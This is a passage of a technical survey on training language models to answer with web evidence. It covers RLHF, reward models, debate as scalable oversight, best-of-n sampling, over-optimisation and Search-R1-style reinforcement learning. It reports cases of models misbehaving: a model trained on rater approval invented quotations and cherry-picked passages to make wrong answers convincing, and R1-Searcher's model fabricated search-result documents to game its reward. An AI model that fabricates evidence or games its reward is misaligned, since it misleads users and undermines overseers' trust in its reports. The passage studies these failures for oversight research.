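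Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested more directly whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. A small model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, answered two-choice questions about long passages (about 5,000 tokens on average) and argued for each answer it chose. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage and earned twice as much for a correct decision.

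The researchers trained the model with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. After training, evaluators approved the model's answers more often, by 6.0 percentage points with the first reward model and 9.4 with the second, but its accuracy barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with the first reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with the second.

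The trained model often invented evidence. For a question about open-access journals, it made up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to favour the wrong answer. WebGPT's check on quotations would have stopped the invented ones but not the real fragments.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with how Wen and colleagues trained their model. The code cut each passage to about 480 tokens before passing it to the model. Using GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, Chandna and colleagues found that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all. Since the model usually lacked the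 information it needed and the reward model couldn't check answers against the passage, training could teach the model little except how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, training raised its accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they went back to incomplete passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. The missing text therefore greatly affects accuracy but does not fully explain the original result.

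Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and report that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. The original paper's first author told them that withholding the passage from the reward model was intentional, because judges in earlier research had not seen the full text either.

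The numbers from Wen and colleagues are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people. WebGPT and GopherCite partly share the disputed conditions, since their reward models also judge an answer without the full source. But these reward models receive genuine quotations, and the systems can search real pages for a correct answer. The risk of misleading people is probably greatest on questions for which the model cannot find good evidence but can find something that looks like it.

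### Debate between models

Nakano et al. and Menick et al. both suggested debate as a remedy for cherry-picking. Geoffrey Irving, who later worked on GopherCite, proposed the method with two colleagues in 2018. Two models argue for opposing positions, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. With cited answers, one model would quote evidence for a claim and the other would look for evidence against it. If the first cited a single striking study, the second could quote failed attempts to replicate it.

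Debate could also help with claims that no single quotation can establish, such as "no US president was ever an AI researcher". The opponent needs only one counterexample to refute such a claim. If it searches hard and finds none, the judge has some reason to accept the claim.

Many tests of debate use reading comprehension, where the debaters have an article and the judge does not. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the judge is told that a program compares each quotation with the article and labels it verified if the text matches exactly. The judge is also told to distrust all other quotations, including text a debater has merely put in quotation marks. The researchers adapted these instructions from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which also used a "naive" judge with only the question and two possible answers,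 and an "expert" judge with the whole story. Comparing a debate's judge with these two shows how much of the missing information the debate supplies.

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave human judges one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Earlier work had found that this did not help judges, so the researchers added a round of counter-arguments, which did not help either.

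*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier experiments comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Debate can do better when the judge cannot see the passage, but its advantage shrinks when the judge can. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from bringing evidence to the judge's attention, and less from helping the judge reason about it. Raters of cited web answers see only what the model chose to quote, which puts them closer to the judge without the passage, so the results more favourable to debate are more relevant here.

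Debate would be useful for training only if models that won more debates also helped the judge find the truth more often. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found a small but statistically significant relationship between the two when judges could not see the story being debated. Training a single model to argue for an assigned answer worked less well. The judge did not know how strong the case for the other answer was and could not compare the two arguments, and a model without an opponent could more easily exploit the judge's weaknesses.

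In their own experiments, Elasky and colleagues used a simpler form of debate. A strong model solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, whose solutions a program can check. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, and compared the results with those from consultancy.

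| Debating model | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (consistent with chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (consistent with chance) |

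Where debate helped, judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This is especially valuable in training, where each false acceptance rewards the model for a mistake. The critic's first statement provided almost all of the benefit. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a developer could save money by using one critique per answer.

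Elasky and colleagues found that in the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it. These judges did much less checking with a critic than without one. The researchers caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and that the pairs that benefited were also the more capable ones.

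Their judges were language models, which could test an objection by working through code or a puzzle. An objection to an ELI5 answer might be a quotation from another website. A program can confirm that the quoted words are on the page. But unlike in a reading test, where the article settles the question, both debaters may find genuine web pages that support them. The judge then has to decide which page to trust, as WebGPT's raters did in the third step of their comparisons.

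## Training against human preferences

Nakano and colleagues used their demonstrations to teach GPT-3 to browse and their comparisons to train a reward model. They then tried reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling as ways to get higher-scoring answers. They used models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each stage had its own set of questions, so during reinforcement learning the reward model scored answers to questions that were new to it.

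### Behaviour cloning

At each step of a demonstration, the model reads the description of the browser and learns to predict what the contractor wrote next. The loss has the same form as in pre-training but covers only the contractor's text:

loss = −Σ log p(token | description, earlier tokens)

Developers usually stop training when the loss on held-out examples stops falling. Nakano and colleagues held out about 4 per cent of the demonstrations, but found that the reward model's score for the model's answers usually kept rising after the held-out loss had reached its minimum. They therefore used the score to decide when to stop, which meant three passes through the demonstrations for the largest model. A likely explanation is that most questions have many good search queries, but the held-out loss counts only the contractor's query as correct.

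The researchers also tuned the sampling temperature, which sets how often the model picks less probable tokens, and settled on 0.8. Tuning the cloned model closed much of the gap they had first seen between cloning and reinforcement learning. If they had used a carelessly tuned clone as the baseline, they would have credited reinforcement learning with gains that tuning could achieve with very little effort.

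### The reward model

To make the reward model, the researchers took the cloned model, removed the last layer, which produces token probabilities, and trained the network to output a single number. It reads a question, an answer and the answer's quotations. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

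The function σ is called the sigmoid. Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance for each answer. A gap of one point means that about 73 per cent of raters would prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of two points means about 88 per cent. Chess ratings work on the same principle. When the rater preferred A, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

If A scores one point more than B and the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap nearly three times as strongly. A tie counts as half a vote for each answer, so its loss is the average of the two cases, which is smallest when the scores are equal.

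Only differences between scores affect this loss. Adding five points to every answer's score would not change the loss, so a score of 2 does not by itself mean that an answer is good.

Nakano and colleagues trained the final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and kept 5,500 for evaluation. They reused comparisons they had collected while tuning earlier versions, so the answers came from models of various sizes and stages of training. This saved labour, but it meant that few of the answers came from models trained by reinforcement learning.

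GopherCite's 7-billion-parameter reward model scores answers from a 280-billion-parameter model. Its 33,242 training pairs included 5,817 that Menick and colleagues built from FEVER, rather than collecting them from their own raters. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset in which people had marked claims as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. Some of the constructed pairs set a correct answer against its negation. Others contained the same answer twice, once with the real quotation and once with random sentences, so the reward model could tell them apart only by checking whether the quotation was relevant. The researchers rated 50 of the constructed pairs themselves and agreed with the automatic label on 87 per cent.

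### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting

WebGPT's researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In each round:

1. The model runs many browsing sessions and writes an answer at the end of each.
2. The reward model scores the answers.
3. A separate network estimates, at each point in a session, what reward to expect.
4. The algorithm makes the model's tokens more probable where the session turned out better than expected and less probable where it turned out worse, while limiting how much the model changes in one round.

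The reward model learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores for very different ones are little better than guesses. To keep the model close to familiar territory, the researchers subtracted a penalty:

reward = r(answer) − 0.02 × Σ log [p(token) / p₀(token)]

Here p is the probability that the current model gives to a token, p₀ is the probability that the cloned model gives to it, and the sum covers every token the model wrote in the session. The average of this sum over many sessions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when the two models behave identically.

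Nakano and colleagues stopped training the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters, after 18 rounds, when the divergence had reached about 12 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) per session. The penalty at that point was quite weak, at only 0.24 points of reward, and they say that stopping early partly replaced tuning it. They used human judgements to compare a couple of stopping points for this model.

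A session can have up to a hundred actions but gets only one score, at the end, so it is hard to tell which actions affected it. The researchers found that answering explained slightly more of the variation in scores than browsing did, although answering takes far fewer steps. So they had the model write 15 extra answers from each session's quotations, which roughly halved the number of sessions needed for the same improvement.

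GopherCite's training followed the same plan with a different algorithm, advantage actor-critic. It also penalised divergence from the fine-tuned model because, according to Menick and colleagues, the model can otherwise collapse into producing a single high-scoring response.

### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, WebGPT researches the question n times, from the first search to the finished answer, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. The researchers used n = 4, 16 or 64. This method requires no further training, but answering each question takes n times as much computation.

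Choosing the best of several answers also moves the system away from the cloned model, and there is a formula for how far. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give it as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64 this is about 3.2 nats, compared with 12 nats for the reinforcement learning run. The two numbers are not directly comparable as amounts of optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than sampling to achieve the same improvement, since a model can change in many ways that don't affect its reward.

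### WebGPT's results on ELI5

Raters preferred the best-of-64 system's answers to the cloned model's 68 per cent of the time, and they preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers to the cloned model's 58 per cent of the time. These preferences correspond to gaps of about 0.75 and 0.32 points on the reward model's scale. Applying best-of-n sampling to the reinforcement learning model gave little improvement over applying it to the cloned model, so Nakano and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of the systems they evaluated further.

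Raters preferred the best-of-64 system's answers to those of the human demonstrators, who had used the same browser, 56 per cent of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69 per cent of the time. Ties counted as half a preference. An earlier retrieval system, which used much less computing power, was preferred to the Reddit answers 23 per cent of the time.

Raters should prefer the answers of a model that only imitates its demonstrators about 50 per cent of the time, or perhaps slightly more if it makes fewer careless mistakes. The 56 per cent result suggests that the system learned something from the comparisons that it did not learn from the demonstrations. But raters in this test followed the same procedure that had produced the training data, so the result shows that the system became better at satisfying the raters' instructions, which cover support from sources and not truth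 directly.

The Reddit result looks more impressive, but Nakano and colleagues consider it less meaningful, for several reasons:

- They removed the citations to make the answers look alike, which made facts harder to check even with a search engine.
- The brief instructions left raters to apply their own criteria, so it is hard to know what a preference was based on.
- WebGPT's style differs from that of a Reddit comment, so raters could often have guessed which answer was which.
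- Some Reddit answers contained links that raters were told not to follow, which may have counted against those answers.
- People ask on ELI5 for original, simplified explanations, but the researchers did not want to judge answers on originality or simplicity. Many questions also attract only a few low-effort replies.

Menick and colleagues compared GopherCite's answers with top Reddit answers, using only questions whose top answer cited a web address, and they left the sources visible. Raters preferred GopherCite's answers 42.9 per cent of the time. Comparing the two percentages does not show which system is better, because the questions, raters and instructions all differed. The choice of opponent also matters, since Reddit users who cite sources are presumably harder to beat than Reddit users in general.

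### Why sampling beat reinforcement learning

Both methods used the same reward model, so its quality alone cannot explain the difference between 68 and 58 per cent. Nakano and colleagues suggest four possible reasons:

- Sampling uses much more computation per question, and extra attempts may help in themselves.
- The web is unpredictable. A system that makes 64 attempts can visit many more sites and choose among them after seeing what each one offered.
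- The reward model's training answers came mainly from cloned models and best-of-n sampling, so its scores may be more reliable for answers of that kind.
- Reinforcement learning has many settings to tune, while best-of-n sampling has almost none.

They did not run experiments to separate these explanations. They also suggest that combining the methods gained so little partly because reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs more alike, which leaves less variety to choose from. Menick and colleagues suspected the same cause when GopherCite showed a similar pattern on short factual questions.

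The first two reasons apply particularly to browsing. If a model searches once and opens a poor page, good writing cannot make up for it. Running 64 sessions gives the model a good chance of finding a better page. This requires more computing power at the time of answering, and Nakano and colleagues still saw a use for reinforcement learning when that power is limited.

### What more data and larger models add

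For their scaling experiments, the researchers replaced human judgements with the scores of a validation reward model, which they had trained on a separate part of the comparisons. They found:

| What they doubled | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Number of demonstrations | Answers score about 0.13 points higher |
| Number of parameters in the answering model | Answers score about 0.09 points higher |
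| Number of comparisons | Reward model's accuracy rises by about 1.8 percentage points |
| Number of parameters in the reward model | Reward model's accuracy rises by about 0.4 percentage points |

A gain of 0.13 points means raters would prefer the new answers about 53 per cent of the time. The researchers would have needed about 6,200 more demonstrations, or about 1,550 hours of work, to achieve it. The trends for model size were noisier than those for data.

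Sampling more answers and using a larger model both use more computing power, so the researchers looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount between them. Some sampling was generally worthwhile, but drawing very many samples from a small model wasted computation. The efficient combinations they chose were the best of 4 answers for the smallest model, the best of 16 for the middle one and the best of 64 for the largest.

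### Estimating the effect of best-of-n

To estimate how answer quality changes with n, Nakano and colleagues generate N answers once and calculate the average result over every possible group of n. This is less wasteful than generating many separate groups. In each group, they select the answer with the highest score from the original reward model, which they call the training score, and then score that answer with the validation reward model.

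They sort the N answers from the lowest training score to the highest. The answer in position i wins a group when it is in the group and all the other n − 1 members come from the i − 1 positions below it. Its share of the wins is therefore

weight(i) = C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

With N = 4 and n = 2 there are six possible pairs. The lowest answer never wins, the second wins one pair, the third wins two and the top answer wins three, so the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Suppose the validation scores of the four answers, in the same order, are 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5. The estimate for best-of-2 is

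0 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 0.1 + 2/6 × 0.6 + 3/6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.47

The plain mean, which is the expected score of a single answer, is 0.35. Choosing the better of two answers therefore adds about 0.12 points. The same four answers also give estimates for larger groups:

| n | Weights, from lowest to highest training score | Estimated validation score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.47 |
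| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 |

### Over-optimisation

The last row of the table shows a small case of over-optimisation. The training score of the chosen answer cannot fall as n grows, because there are more answers to choose from. The validation score rises at first but falls between n = 3 and n = 4, because the answer with the highest training score does not have the highest validation score. A drop like this could easily be chance with four answers to one question, but over thousands of questions it would mean that choosing the highest-scoring answers had begun to favour those that the reward model overrates.

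In WebGPT's experiments, the validation scores predicted human preferences well for best-of-n up to 64. Nakano and colleagues expected the scores to become too optimistic at much larger values of n, because the validation reward model has its own weaknesses. The scores were already less reliable for models trained with reinforcement learning, so a developer who relied on the scores for those models could miss when answers stopped improving.

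Gao and colleagues, two of whom had worked on WebGPT, measured the effect on a larger scale. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard to label the preferred answer in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimised answers against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The tasks were general instructions rather than web research.

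With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the improvement runs out. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero, the unoptimised model's score, at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to data with n up to 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it with n up to 60,000.

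With larger proxies or more comparisons, the gold score rose further before it declined. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger answering model gained less from optimisation, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller model's.

Some of the shortfall is the ordinary effect of choosing by a noisy measurement. If a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, the expected true gain is

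true gain = proxy gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If quality and noise vary equally, half of each increase in the proxy score reflects better quality. This noise slows progress but can never make the answers worse. The drop in gold scores that Gao and colleagues observed must have another cause, such as the proxy wrongly giving very high scores to answers with unusual features.

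Their results complicate the WebGPT account in two ways. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence and acted much like early stopping, though they warn that other training settings might change this. When they compared methods at the same proxy score, reinforcement learning initially had a lower gold score than best-of-n sampling but reached a higher peak. Over-optimisation therefore does not always put reinforcement learning at a disadvantage, and WebGPT's result may owe more to the particular answers its reward model was trained on.

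How much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support was left open. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simplified model, in which the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s:

gain ≤ s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), moving further from the starting model cannot raise the limit on improvement. The researchers recommend increasing K in step with log(pM), because a larger K risks over-optimisation and a smaller one misses possible improvement.

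As a rough illustration, WebGPT's 16,000 comparisons give a logarithm of about 10.4 if p is 1, and less if p is smaller. The reinforcement learning run stopped at about 12 nats. The formula is too simple to show that this was too far, particularly as the 12 nats include changes in browsing as well as in answers. More data help only slowly under the formula, since doubling the comparisons adds at most 0.7 nats to the budget. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, Aouad and colleagues found that this type of curve explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in results. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model in place of people, so neither set of experiments tests what happens when human raters make systematic mistakes.

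### GopherCite's results

Menick and colleagues measured the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported by the accompanying quotations. They used questions from ELI5 and from Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions that annotators had answered from Wikipedia.

| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| With reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
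| Fine-tuned model, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| With reinforcement learning, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Annotators' answers and evidence | 83.5% | not available |

On both question sets, choosing among answers with the reward model helped more than reinforcement learning alone. Adding reinforcement learning slightly lowered the best-of-64 result on Natural Questions but raised the best ELI5 result by 9 points. The loss of variety may partly explain this difference, and the researchers also point out that reinforcement learning used four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions.

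These differences are uncertain. After filtering, the researchers had complete ratings for only 121 ELI5 questions, so the margins of error are about 7 points, similar to those for the factual questions. The filtering also made ELI5 easier, because questions whose best Reddit answer cites a source are more likely to have an answer that a source can support. The researchers chose 64 and 16 samples because these numbers worked best in their tests, which probably makes the top figures slightly too high.

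On ELI5, the share of plausible answers from the reinforcement learning model fell as the reward model chose from more candidates. This could be mild over-optimisation, with the reward model increasingly picking answers that had good quotations but did not quite address the question.

Raters preferred GopherCite's factual answers to those written by annotators 49.5 per cent of the time.

### Declining to answer

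A system can also use the reward model's score to decide whether to answer. GopherCite replaces its best answer with "I don't know" if that answer scores below a fixed threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system answer fewer questions but improves the average quality of its answers.

When GopherCite attempted only 70 per cent of the questions, its share of good answers rose from 80 to about 90 per cent on Natural Questions, and from 67 to about 80 per cent on ELI5. Menick and colleagues found that the reward model's score was better for deciding which questions to skip than the probability GopherCite assigned to its own answer. The 90 per cent is higher than the annotators' 83.5 per cent, but the annotators' figure includes the questions GopherCite skipped.

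Out of 100 factual questions, the system would produce:

| | Good answers | Bad answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering everything | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Answering 70 | 63 | 7 | 30 |

The threshold withholds 13 bad answers but also 17 good ones, so the score is a useful but imprecise sign of a bad answer.

Whether the threshold is worth using depends on how much harm a bad answer does. If a good answer is worth 1, no answer 0 and a bad answer −c, answering everything is worth 80 − 20c and answering 70 questions is worth 63 − 7c. The threshold is therefore better when c is more than 17/13, or about 1.3. On ELI5, the same calculation gives 67 good and 33 bad answers without a threshold, and 56 good and 14 bad with one. The cutoff for c is lower there, at 11/19 or about 0.6, because the system makes more mistakes without the threshold.

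The threshold filters answers by the qualities that the reward model learned to predict. An answer such as "wings" to the question about Red Bull can have a good quotation and a high score, and the system would give it with confidence. A single threshold also compares scores across different questions, whereas the preference loss only compares two answers to the same question. GopherCite's reward model was also trained to predict whether each answer was plausible and supported, which may be why one threshold worked for all questions.

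### Later work on preferences for citations

WebGPT's reward model learned from overall preferences, which do not record how much the citations mattered. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) estimated the influence of citations from 12,249 comparisons in which researchers had judged cited answers to scientific questions. Its regression controlled for the answers' length and content, and the models that wrote them.

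People tended to prefer answers that drew on a wider range of sources but contained fewer citations. An answer was 1.8 percentage points more likely to be preferred if its sources were one standard deviation more diverse than the other answer's, and 3.5 points less likely if it had one standard deviation more citations. These differences are small, and they are correlations. Both patterns also appeared in a second set of 169 comparisons, where people also marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list.

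Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, so Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to four models. Source diversity had a stronger positive effect on all four models' choices than on people's. The same increase in diversity raised an answer's chance of being chosen by 5.2 to 7.5 points, depending on the model. The effect of the number of citations differed between models. Skywork, the only one trained specifically as a reward model, was 12.8 points less likely to choose the answer with more citations. The human judges could open the sources, but the models were given only the answers, so the models' choices cannot have depended on whether the sources supported the claims.

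A developer who optimised hard against Skywork's judgements might therefore end up with a model that omits citations, including necessary ones. WebGPT's instructions offer some protection against this, because they told raters to consider unsupported claims first.

Other researchers have trained models on the narrower task of judging which sentences need a citation. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) sorted web text into eight types and asked people which of two texts needed a citation more. People wanted citations most often for medical text, and the stronger models showed a similar tendency. But models chose sentences with numbers 22.6 per cent less often than people did, and sentences with personal names 20.1 per cent less often. They were up to 27 per cent more likely than people to choose text that a source such as Wikipedia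 had marked as needing a citation.

Ando and Harada used direct preference optimisation to bring the models closer to people's choices. This method trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, which makes training simpler but does not prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested such methods with GPT-4 as the judge and found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Smaller models and those with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not solve the problem. The number of citations is also a simple feature, so a model trained directly on preferences could learn to adjust the count without learning to cite better evidence.

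## Training on questions with checkable answers

Human comparisons are expensive to collect, and a reward model trained on them becomes unreliable under heavy optimisation. Since 2025, many researchers have trained search agents (models that make several searches to answer one question) without human comparisons. They use questions with known answers, and a program or another language model checks the agent's final answer. The idea comes from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by rewarding correct final answers and letting the model work out how to reach them.

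### Search-R1

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to open models from the Qwen2.5 family. The model writes out its reasoning, and when it needs a fact, it writes a query between two markers. A program pauses the model, runs the query on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, inserts the top three passages into the text and lets the model continue. The run ends when the model marks a final answer or has taken four actions.

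One test question was where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. A model trained by reinforcement learning without search wrongly identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered Houston. Search-R1 looked up the fragrance and found that it was Britney Spears's. It then searched for her birthplace, found it was McComb, Mississippi, and ran one more search on McComb before answering.

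The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The model gets no reward for good reasoning or for searching. Jin and colleagues chose not to train a reward model because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward, and because retraining one takes more computation and adds complexity.

The finished text mixes the model's own words with words from Wikipedia, which causes a problem in training. Without a correction, reinforcement learning would make the passages inserted in a successful run more probable, and so train the model to write encyclopedia text that it only needs to read. After a wrong answer, it would push the model away from words it never chose. Jin and colleagues therefore leave the retrieved words out of the loss. For one run, the PPO algorithm maximises

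(1 / Σ I(t)) × Σ I(t) × min{ρ(t) × A(t), clip[ρ(t)] × A(t)}

Here I(t) is 1 if the model wrote token t and 0 if the token came from a search result. The ratio ρ(t) is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The advantage A(t) measures how much better the run turned out than expected. The clip function keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, so raising a good token's probability by more than 20 per cent in one round brings no further benefit.

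Excluding retrieved words from the loss raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average rate of exact matches on seven sets of questions from 34.3 to 43.1 per cent. The 3-billion-parameter model's average rose from 26.2 to 30.3 per cent.

The training questions came from Natural Questions and from HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article. Training included no questions from the other five test sets. All the methods that used retrieval had the same documents and retriever.

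| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly from memory | 13.4% | 18.1% | 22.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.6% | 20.7% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 22.9% | 27.6% | 35.7% |
| One retrieval, then an answer | 27.0% | 30.4% | 28.1% |
| Search-R1 | 32.5% | 43.1% | 47.9% |

Where the researchers tried two starting models, the figures are for the better one. Larger models gained more from learning to search. The 3-billion-parameter version did not score highest on every question set. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-step questions, it answered 26.4 per cent correctly, while a method that only prompts the same model to search answered 32.0 per cent correctly. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, even the 14-billion-parameter version answered only 24.1 per cent correctly.

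The model also learned how much to search. During the first 100 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses became much shorter as it dropped filler. They then grew longer, mostly because it searched more often. Retrieving three passages per search gave a better average score than retrieving one (37.5 per cent) or five (40.0 per cent). Jin and colleagues suggest that irrelevant passages may teach the model not to use search results.

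### Judging each attempt against the others

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the second network that PPO uses to estimate the expected reward. The model attempts the same question several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, a similar project, give the advantage of attempt i as

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

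Suppose five attempts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.49. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.4)/0.49, about +1.22, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.4)/0.49, about −0.82. Every token the model wrote in a correct attempt gets the same +1.22, including those in any useless query.

If only one of the five attempts is correct, that attempt's advantage rises to +2 and the others get −0.5, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

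In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sorted their training questions by how many attempts a prompted model needed to answer each one correctly. They trained one model on a mixture that included questions needing more than 20 attempts, and another on a mixture that replaced these with questions needing 10 to 20. The model trained on the harder mixture searched more and did slightly better, with 60.8 per cent of its answers containing the reference answer, against 58.8 per cent for the other model.

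In Search-R1, GRPO learned faster than PPO, but its reward collapsed in long runs. GRPO finished slightly ahead with three of the four starting models and far behind with the fourth, the 7-billion-parameter base model (35.0 against 43.1 per cent). Jin and colleagues preferred PPO for its stability. On that base model, GRPO with groups of three or five attempts per question also did worse than sampling one attempt, which turns GRPO into an older algorithm called REINFORCE and scored 41.0 per cent.

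### Partial credit

An exact-match reward treats "McComb" as completely wrong if the reference answer is "McComb, Mississippi". ReSearch and R1-Searcher give partial credit with the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the two answers:

F1 = 2 × words in common / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

"McComb" scores 2 × 1/(1 + 2), or about 0.67. "She was born in McComb, Mississippi" scores 2 × 2/(6 + 2), or 0.5, because the extra words lower its score. A wrong answer can also get partial credit. If the reference is "20 June 1837", "20 June 1820" scores 0.67 despite being 17 years off.

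The two projects differ in what else they reward:

| | No words in common with the reference | Wrong format | Searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReSearch | 0.1 if the format is correct | 0 if there is also no overlap | No separate reward |
| R1-Searcher | 0 if the format is correct | 2 points deducted | 0.5 for at least one search, in a first stage only |

R1-Searcher's first training stage used 350 questions to get the model to search at all, regardless of whether its answers were right. When Song and colleagues skipped this stage with a Llama model, the model stopped searching and answered from memory.

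Song and colleagues also compared three ways of scoring answers in the second stage. After training with F1, 60.6 per cent of the model's answers on three test sets contained the reference answer. Rewarding any answer that contained the reference gave 59.5 per cent, but the model learned to write long answers full of irrelevant information. Exact match gave only 39.7 per cent, and nearly all of the shortfall came from two of the three test sets. Search-R1 did well with exact match, so a strict reward can work, though Song and colleagues scored each wrong answer −1.

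Exact match is also a harsh test of a finished model. On HotpotQA, the better 7-billion-parameter version of ReSearch matched the reference answer exactly for 43.5 per cent of questions, but a language model used as a grader accepted 63.6 per cent of its answers. Chen and colleagues consider exact match too strict for answers written in ordinary language.

During R1-Searcher's training, the model sometimes wrote the markers that enclose search results without sending a query, and put invented documents between them. The answer reward did not penalise this because it depended only on the last few words of the text. Song and colleagues had to add a rule to the format check to prohibit it. A developer can avoid the problem more simply by letting only the program write those markers, much as WebGPT's program saves only quotations it finds on the page.

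### What a right answer leaves unchecked

If a question asks where the singer behind a perfume was born, a right-or-wrong reward gives a model that correctly guesses "McComb, Mississippi" the same score as one that looks up the perfume and the singer. A correct answer also gets the same score if it cites an irrelevant page or no page at all. Search-R1 prompts the model only for a short answer, so its training includes no citations to judge.

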